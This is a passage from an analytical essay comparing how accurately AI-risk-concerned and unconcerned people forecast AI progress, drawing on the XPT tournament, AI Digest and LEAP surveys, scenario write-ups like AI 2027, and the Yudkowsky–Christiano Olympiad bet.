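A commenter on the institute's 2023 announcement pointed out that several forecasters whom the organiser of another contest had singled out for strong results, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster did. The commenter acknowledged that this selection was small and possibly biased, but it does show that forecasters can have both a good general record and high concern about AI risk.

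### Criticism of the participants and their answers

Critics have focused on how the experts came to take part. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In a survey, 44% of experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. The expert median may therefore be higher than the median among randomly chosen AI researchers.

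People who stayed in the tournament may also have differed from those who left. Another commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with only 19% of superforecasters. The commenter suggested that superforecasters were used to long tournaments, while an expert willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers was likely to be unusually open to strange ideas. This selection could raise the experts' estimates of AI risk without making them better or worse at predicting benchmarks. The organisers cautioned that the experts who signed up were not a representative sample of their fields.

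McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, doubted that the experts knew much about AI and recalled meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. However, the 2023 report lists well-published researchers from leading academic and industrial laboratories among the experts. Both accounts could be accurate, since McCluskey met only a few of the participants. He also thought that many superforecasters had dismissed recent progress as the latest round of hype, and that the debate was spread across too many questions to change their minds. His account helps to explain why superforecasters gave the benchmark results low probabilities, although he was a participant with strong views.

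Lack of engagement is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement about risk. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that participants in the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but still hardly converged.

Some answers were inconsistent, which weakens any attempt to rank people by concern. The survey after the tournament asked about the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Superforecasters' median was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and AI experts gave 15% by 2070 but 5% by 2100, although an event cannot be less likely to happen by the later date. The questions were worded differently. The 2070 question defined "transformative AI" as such growth, and that label seems to have raised the answers.

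Careless answers add noise, which would probably push the measured correlation towards zero, but they could also create a misleading negative correlation. Someone who hurries through the questions and writes 5% or 10% for every unlikely event will appear worried about extinction and also score badly when most of those events do not happen. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

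### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The AI questions cover the arrival of advanced AI, American spending on computer research and development, employment in rich countries, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, hydrogen prices, carbon capture, solar and wind power, major disease outbreaks, and deaths from nuclear weapons. The institute plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view existential risk differently from those who forecast less well.

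One question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he does, the experts' log score will be better by 2.20, a much larger gap than on the Olympiad question, and if he doesn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by 0.08. However, the AI experts' 9% is the median of five people, and the median across experts in all fields was 3%. The resolution also depends on Bostrom's judgement of what counts as AGI.

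Participants' forecasts differed more on when advanced AI would arrive. The XPT defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview and learn a difficult video game quickly. The median superforecaster expected such a system in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. Both medians will have been far too late if one appears before 2030, though the experts' will have been closer. If none has appeared by then, it will still be too early to judge either date.

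## Surveys of AI forecasters since late 2024

The XPT's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Later surveys asked about 2025 and 2026, and many of their questions have resolved. The two main ones are a survey by the website AI Digest, whose respondents were mostly worried about AI, and LEAP, whose panel is broader. Both collected the data needed to compare each person's concern with their accuracy, but neither appears to have published that comparison. Their results still show which groups misjudged the pace of AI and by how much.

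### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted it through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, and kept 421 respondents after filtering the data (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Every question was optional. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

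Three quarters of the AI Digest respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome for humanity. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers did, depending on how the question was worded.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
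| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |
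| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% chance | Yes | n/a |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | n/a |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating | Medium | 40% chance | Not scored | n/a |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating | Low | 65% chance | Yes | n/a |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, about what good calibration would produce. But only a minority of respondents gave intervals (RE-Bench had 149 valid intervals from 380 respondents), and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld figure is probably out of date, because the official result changed after Epoch AI wrote its analysis.

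The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Part of the error arose because Binksmith and colleagues told respondents the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had expected the same gain in log-odds from the correct starting point, their median forecast would have been about 71%, which would have cut the error by nearly half. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found another cause. Many had misjudged how companies would behave, rather than what AI could do, by expecting them to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

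Revenue was a much larger surprise. Many respondents extrapolated that it would double or triple in a year, but combined revenue grew about 4.8 times, from roughly $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. A much smaller group answered the same questions on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* and made almost the same error. Its revenue forecast, from eight people, was $16.3 billion. But that group was too optimistic about benchmarks, with a FrontierMath forecast of 65.7%, about 25 points too high.

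Respondents also greatly overestimated how concerned the public would become about technology. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and fears about AI safety to attract public attention.

On OpenAI's risk ratings, the median forecasts scored slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Their Brier scores were 0.16 for cybersecurity, 0.12 for autonomy and 0.49 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for an average of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. The average depends on a debatable decision to resolve the last question as a yes. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues said that they would be unable to resolve it because OpenAI had changed how it tracked such risks. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes on the grounds that GPT-5.2 seemed able to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Without that question, the average is a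 respectable 0.14. If the yes is correct, a group made up mostly of worried people underestimated one of the few specific dangers in the survey.

### Short and long timelines

Epoch AI came closest to testing concern when it compared forecasters by timeline. On the five benchmarks, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The medians were +0.023 and +0.088. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference in averages at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

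That p-value implies a 95% range for the true difference of about −0.09 to +0.24, where a positive number means people with longer timelines were more accurate. Individual scores ran from about −6 to +2, so even a difference of 0.24 would be small. If each group had about 200 people, the observed difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations. This is good evidence that timelines made little difference to benchmark accuracy in 2025, but weaker evidence about the effect of concern about AI risk.

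A person's timeline depends partly on how they interpret benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They could make the same benchmark forecasts, because much of their disagreement is about whether benchmark gains bring human-level AI closer.

Using timelines as a proxy for concern also makes any relationship between concern and accuracy look weaker. Suppose that concern has a true correlation of 0.3 with accuracy and 0.4 with short timelines, and that timelines are related to accuracy only through concern. The expected correlation between timelines and accuracy is then 0.12, and splitting people into two groups reduces it to about 0.1. A survey of 400 people would have roughly an even chance of detecting a correlation that small.

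The makeup of the sample is a more serious obstacle. If everyone answered the risk question, only about 100 respondents gave 10% or less, and even they had chosen to spend time forecasting benchmarks for an AI newsletter. Researchers who are unworried because they think AI is overhyped would have been unlikely to take part. The unworried respondents probably followed AI more closely than unworried people in general, so their scores would be weak evidence of how well other unworried people would have forecast.

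Comparing the accuracy of high-risk and low-risk respondents would still be useful. With groups of about 300 and 100 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.22 standard deviations, small enough to detect a moderate effect. Binksmith and colleagues intended to make this comparison, writing that the background questions would let them see who forecast best, including "high vs low risk". They also published charts of each risk group's forecasts. However, the results that Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project published in early 2026 compared accuracy only by timeline.

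The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027* and helped run the survey, published the rankings of some of its own staff. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, which put all three in the top tenth. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. Someone who expected everything to happen quickly would have gained on the first question and lost on the second. The results show that people who take AI risk seriously can forecast well, but not that their concern helped, because the three study AI forecasting professionally and the list includes only staff who agreed to be named.

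The same post suggests that AI is "naively" on track to reach human level in 2030, because the respondents were about right on benchmarks and that was their median date. But in the timeline comparison, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 were just as accurate on the benchmarks, so the same reasoning would also put AI on track for their later dates.

The 2026 edition, which closed on 25 January 2026, asked about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its results will not be final until the end of the year. A survey that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) began in late 2024 will provide another test. He asked readers for 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030, about both AI capabilities and the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe. Respondents stated their concern before the outcomes were known, which is necessary for a fair comparison of concern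 and accuracy.

### LEAP's panel

LEAP's organisers chose their experts to reduce self-selection. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes recruiting 339 people whom policymakers might plausibly consult. They include 76 computer scientists, more than half of them professors, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and their answers are weighted to represent the US population. The surveys began in June 2025 and will continue for three years.

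Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of professions on each relevant question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the differences may be real. They are too few to support the common belief that economists are sceptical of AI progress and company employees are enthusiastic about it.

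Disagreement within each profession was much larger. Murphy and colleagues calculated that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's uncertainty. Panellists' accuracy can therefore vary widely, but their disagreements may be unrelated to concern about AI risk.

### How LEAP's forecasts have done

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He drew on LEAP's results and on his own forecasts as a panellist. The table combines his figures with those in the institute's reports. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The METR time horizon is the length of software task that AI systems complete with 80% reliability, measured by how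 long the task takes a human expert.

| Question | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Experts 33% | As above |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours, public 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
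| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts were the furthest off. AI systems passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early, and the public's forecast was even lower. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most panellists, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

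The programming result is less certain than the table suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems. A reader pointed out in a comment that this meant five correct answers out of fifteen, and that the four best earlier models had solved one each. On a test this short, a model with a true success rate of one in three could easily get between two and eight right. Todd gives the record at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight out of fifteen. Both figures are above the experts' median forecast for 2026, which corresponds to about two problems. A quarter of the superforecasters were less cautious about the longer term, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

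After METR's new record in May, the experts' forecast implied only about 10% more growth in the rest of 2026. Todd says AI systems reached three hours in April, while the Forecasting Research Institute dates METR's published measurement to 8 May. In October, Todd thought his earlier forecast of six hours was on track.

A forecast of the share of working hours spent using AI shows how much the starting figure matters. According to Todd, most panellists expected the share to be 4% at the end of 2025, and it was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues report that panellists saw a starting figure of 2%, which researchers later replaced with a range whose midpoint was 4.1% for November 2024. Most panellists therefore expected the share to double from the figure they saw. If Todd's 5.7% comes from the same series as the revised figure, the share grew by about two fifths, so they overestimated its growth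 even though they underestimated its level.

A review done before the forecasts' deadlines tends to find that people underestimated progress, as with the XPT's Olympiad question, because forecasts of too much progress can't be shown wrong until the deadline. Todd includes one probable overestimate of his own, a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and more may appear as the deadlines arrive. But this bias cannot explain the FrontierMath error, because no later result can make the median forecasts for that benchmark accurate.

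The mistakes Todd identified in his own forecasts may explain why so many others were also too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also treated an increase from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as an increase from 10% to 20%. Anyone who made the same two assumptions would have been too low on most benchmarks, whether or not they worried about AI.

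### A famous mathematics problem

Researchers made an even larger error about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers rewards for solving the seven prize problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them.

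In September 2026, less than two years after the researchers made their forecasts, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a second problem, 28 years before their median date. AI had already settled other well-known questions. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, which the mathematician Noga Alon called "arguably the best known problem" in its field, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

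The forecast from LEAP's panel was closer but still far too slow. In August and September 2025, its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and the three groups gave similar answers. If the chance were the same each year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, which would mean about 10% in the first year. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. LEAP's question was also easier to satisfy, because substantial help from AI would count.

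Todd does not break down the 2024 survey by concern about extinction. A breakdown of this question alone would probably reveal little, because when nearly everyone misses by decades, the gap between worried and unworried respondents would have to be very large to matter. The result is more relevant to how far to trust researchers' long-range forecasts in general, including the reassuring ones.

### Comparing LEAP panellists' concern with their accuracy

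LEAP now has the data for a better test than the XPT's. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, so analysts could compare each person's answer with their 2025 forecasts. The institute also asked for separate estimates assuming slow and rapid AI progress. With those, analysts could compare panellists who agree on how dangerous rapid progress would be but disagree on how fast AI will progress, or the reverse. The XPT's scoring did not separate these two beliefs.

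Panellists answered the catastrophe questions after seeing the FrontierMath and programming results of late 2025 and the new METR record of May 2026, and these may have changed how worried they were. Scoring only outcomes after 10 June would reduce this problem but not remove it, because panellists' concern may still reflect earlier surprises and the same people may keep making the same kind of error.

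Answers to a repeated question suggest how large such changes might be. In the first and eighth waves, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that. If concern, which this question did not measure, changed to a similar extent, measuring it in 2026 would put some people in the wrong group.

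If that many people answered both the first and ninth waves, a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about ±0.12, slightly narrower than the XPT's ±0.15. When the institute launched LEAP, it planned to score individuals and groups as questions resolved. After the fourth wave, it wrote that it was excited to find out what its most accurate forecasters believed about other topics. It does not appear to have published an analysis of how forecasters' accuracy varied with their concern about AI.

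### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen months. This assessment is generous to some leaders, such as Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

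LEAP's early results support the rest of the ranking, at least for 2025. In the first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. Superforecasters agreed with experts in 69% of cases, expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. AI advanced faster than the experts expected, so the public and superforecasters would usually have scored worse where they expected less progress than the experts.

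By spring 2026, however, the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. Their median forecast for when AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They also expected artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than the experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050. Those forecasts have not resolved, so it is too early to say whether the superforecasters are now more accurate. The change does show that their earlier caution was not fixed, so their 2022 record is a poor guide to their current forecasts.

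Todd says that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026. However, forecasters underestimated both AI companies' revenue and what their systems could do.

FrontierMath is the only benchmark that allows a rough comparison between a mostly worried group and a broader one. By January 2025, the median AI Digest respondent expected a score of 40% at the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. Later in 2025, the typical LEAP panellist expected a score below Todd's 32% at the end of 2026. The AI Digest respondents, the mostly worried group, did far better, but OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of a 24% score helped them. Before that announcement, their median forecast for 2025 had been below 24%, so AI passed that forecast before the year began.

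The AI Digest respondents had also chosen to answer a survey about benchmarks, whereas LEAP's organisers recruited many economists and policy specialists who may rarely look at benchmarks. AI Digest respondents with longer timelines forecast the benchmarks as well as those with shorter ones. The group's success is therefore more likely due to close attention to recent results than to expectations about the distant future, and people who are unworried about AI risk can follow those results just as closely.

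## Public predictions by well-known worried and unworried people

Public arguments about AI usually cite what well-known people predicted in essays, interviews and bets, and seldom cite forecasting tournaments. Some of these predictions can now be checked. The records cover many of the people whose warnings the public hears, but nobody set the questions in advance or made sure that failed predictions were kept along with successful ones.

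### The case that the worried were right

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference and found that talk of AI risk dominated it. He knew the movement mainly for its work on global health and farm animals, and he wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology nobody had built was drawing it away from people it could help. Matthews (2026) withdrew this criticism completely in *The AI people have been right a lot*.

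In the summer of 2015, OpenAI did not exist, and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Matthews saw no joint warnings from computer scientists and no preparations by insurers, and he took this as a sign that there was little to worry about. The people at the conference thought AI would probably improve quickly and could remake the economy, and several staked their careers on it. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic and helped start the study of what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews concludes that the mainstream institutions were either bad at prediction or had little reason to attempt it.

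He adds that people from the same circle have since done well on predictions with specific dates. He cites Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's forecasts for 2025 and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the growth of AI. He now trusts this community "much, much more", but still doubts its wilder predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year.

Matthews's argument deserves weight because seeing in 2015 that AI would matter was harder than guessing next year's benchmark score, and because he is arguing against his own earlier judgement (though he now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded AI safety). But he credits these people with openness to a possibility, which can't be scored because it has no date. He also says that Askell and Shlegeris had not yet turned to AI safety full time in 2015.

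Unworried people had also taken AI seriously, and had done so earlier. Yann LeCun has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and in 1999 Ray Kurzweil was predicting human-level machines. Matthews's evidence distinguishes people who took AI seriously from people who didn't, not the worried from the unworried.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

The best-known successful forecast by a worried person is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which Daniel Kokotajlo posted on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. At the time, he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and meant to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia", so he was clearly worried before the outcomes were known. He wrote the forecast one year at a time, asking what would most plausibly follow if the previous year had gone as he described.

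In his story, chatbots in 2022 are fun but erratic. In 2023 the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and in 2024 the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By 2025 developers focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before they answer. In 2026, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned."

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims from the first three years. The grades below come from its yearly counts because its printed totals contain addition errors.

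| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected in a story where each year builds on the last. Every claim graded wrong was at least somewhat speculative when Kokotajlo made it. The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relying mostly on intuition and an occasional web search, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later became Kokotajlo's co-author.

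Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology, and that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into hostile territories by 2026, and said he had "basically missed this". He also expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did. He expected developers to train AI assistants on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research.

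His technical claims were therefore more accurate than his claims about society, as the 2025 grading also showed. Some of his clearest misses were about harm, a subject on which a worried forecaster might claim special insight. He did not exaggerate everything, however. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and told Collier that the true number was already in the billions.

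### AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The group has twice compared the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that real progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

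The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project averaged within each subject first so that computing power would not dominate the result. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group gave a sensible reason for its method, which produced the less flattering figure, but another fair grader could have reported 84%.

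By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI progress had sped up, but the list of predictions had also changed. The new grading left out the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor SWE-bench result. The chapter "China Wakes Up" was graded a miss because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects into a national effort. Revenue has been well above what the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

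Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, but points out that it described the course its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. The two can differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives coding automation a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 10% in each of the next three years, and smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that it has arrived doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the scenario he helped to write. If no such coder has arrived by the end of 2027, people who read the scenario as his central estimate will call him wrong, even though it will be too early to judge his forecast.

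Kokotajlo's earlier scenario could cause the same confusion, because one version was subtitled "Daniel's median future". No detailed story can be a median in the ordinary sense. If each of five yearly chapters has a 60% chance of being broadly right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole story has about an 8% chance of being broadly right.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *How did Leo do* (2026) summarises its main claims as AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, an inevitable race between the United States and China, and a world unprepared for any of it. Matthews reports that Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026 and that the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. Many readers thought the forecast extravagant, but it was on course to be 20–26% below the actual figure.

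The review's poster had Claude check the essay's claims against evidence up to March 2026. At first the review gave little space to China, which was central to Aschenbrenner's argument. A reader objected that Chinese spending on AI was tiny compared with American spending, and that Beijing was hindering its own companies by discouraging imports of Nvidia chips. The poster then added a section on China. Aschenbrenner's record looks excellent on investment and weaker on geopolitics, and the deadline for his most important prediction, AGI by 2027, has not passed.

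### Forecasts by people who are not worried

Kurzweil expects fast progress but does not much fear it. The other people below have doubted that current methods will soon produce human-level AI, and have not fully shared the worry about extinction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the hardest to classify, because he fears many present harms of AI and supports strict regulation.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Who judged it |
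|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999: a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Deadline not reached | A panel, under the terms of a 2002 bet |
| Yann LeCun | January 2022: trained on text alone, even a "GPT-5000" will never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | GPT-4 and other models answered such questions correctly | Users who asked them |
| Gary Marcus | March 2024: no massive advance in 2024, meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | GPT-5 came in August 2025, but OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 | No agreed judge |
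| Gary Marcus | Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of AI progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 | Todd |
| François Chollet | December 2024: OpenAI's o3 might score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | o3 scored 3% | The ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded |
| Ege Erdil | April 2025: AI able to replace remote workers will arrive around 2045 | Deadline not reached | Nobody yet |

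LeCun wrongly said "never" about a skill that AI systems acquired soon afterwards. His defenders can reply that stating his example added it to the text available for training, but the models also handled variations on it. Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt is as clear a failure as any in this section. Marcus's forecast for 2024 is harder to judge. As he predicted, GPT-5 did not appear that year, but o3 raised the record on FrontierMath more than tenfold, which a reader could reasonably call a massive advance.

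Chollet's record is mixed. He designed ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and in June 2024 he launched a prize, arguing that progress towards general AI had stalled. Six months later o3 scored 75.7% on the original puzzles. Chollet called this a surprising advance, and then correctly predicted that o3 would struggle with the next set. Erdil's forecast shows why a sceptic's predictions can take years to test. He will have been badly wrong if AI that can replace remote workers arrives in 2030, but a slow year before then is only weak evidence that he is right.

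Kurzweil has the longest record. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong later assessed a sample of his predictions for the same year and judged fewer than half to be true. His Turing test forecast is the relevant one here, and developments since 1999 have made it look more plausible. Many experts once thought 2029 was absurdly early, but fewer do now. Kurzweil never shared the fear of extinction from AI.

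### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Mathematical Olympiad

In one exchange, both parties wrote down probabilities for the same event, which avoids many of the usual problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI from human feedback, is worried too, but in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In November 2021 they looked for a question that they disagreed on and that would soon be settled.

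Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of gold and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had put his probability at "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to raise it before the outcome was known and, after emailing him, treated it as exactly 16%.

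Christiano calculated in advance how much credit each man would get. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92%, only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. An observer who began by trusting the two men equally should therefore favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 in the first case and Christiano by 1.1 to 1 in the second.

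In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) relays the company's account that the model took two four-and-a-half-hour exams without tools or the internet. A public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Even here, the wording left room for dispute. Yudkowsky had said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. On the prediction market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion and argued for his more precise version. The competition whose rules they borrowed also required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky had called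 this condition foolish, and OpenAI's model did not meet it, so a scorer who applied it strictly would have answered no.

Yudkowsky, the more worried of the two, was closer, but both men thought the event unlikely. One reader reported that the market had stood at 58% before his bets brought it down to 40%, so amateur traders did better than either of them. Yudkowsky's figure was higher than those the XPT groups gave for gold by July 2025, though they answered in 2022, with less time left before the deadline.

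As Christiano stressed, a single yes-or-no result is little evidence about two people's whole outlooks. He called the bet a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He had first written that Yudkowsky's views should get double the weight if he won, but moved the remark to a footnote when a reader objected that neither man had studied the question for long. Yudkowsky had proposed other tests, such as whether the world economy would double within a four-year span before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but they could not find terms that would pay out in time.

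### Failures by people who are worried now

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, but said it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

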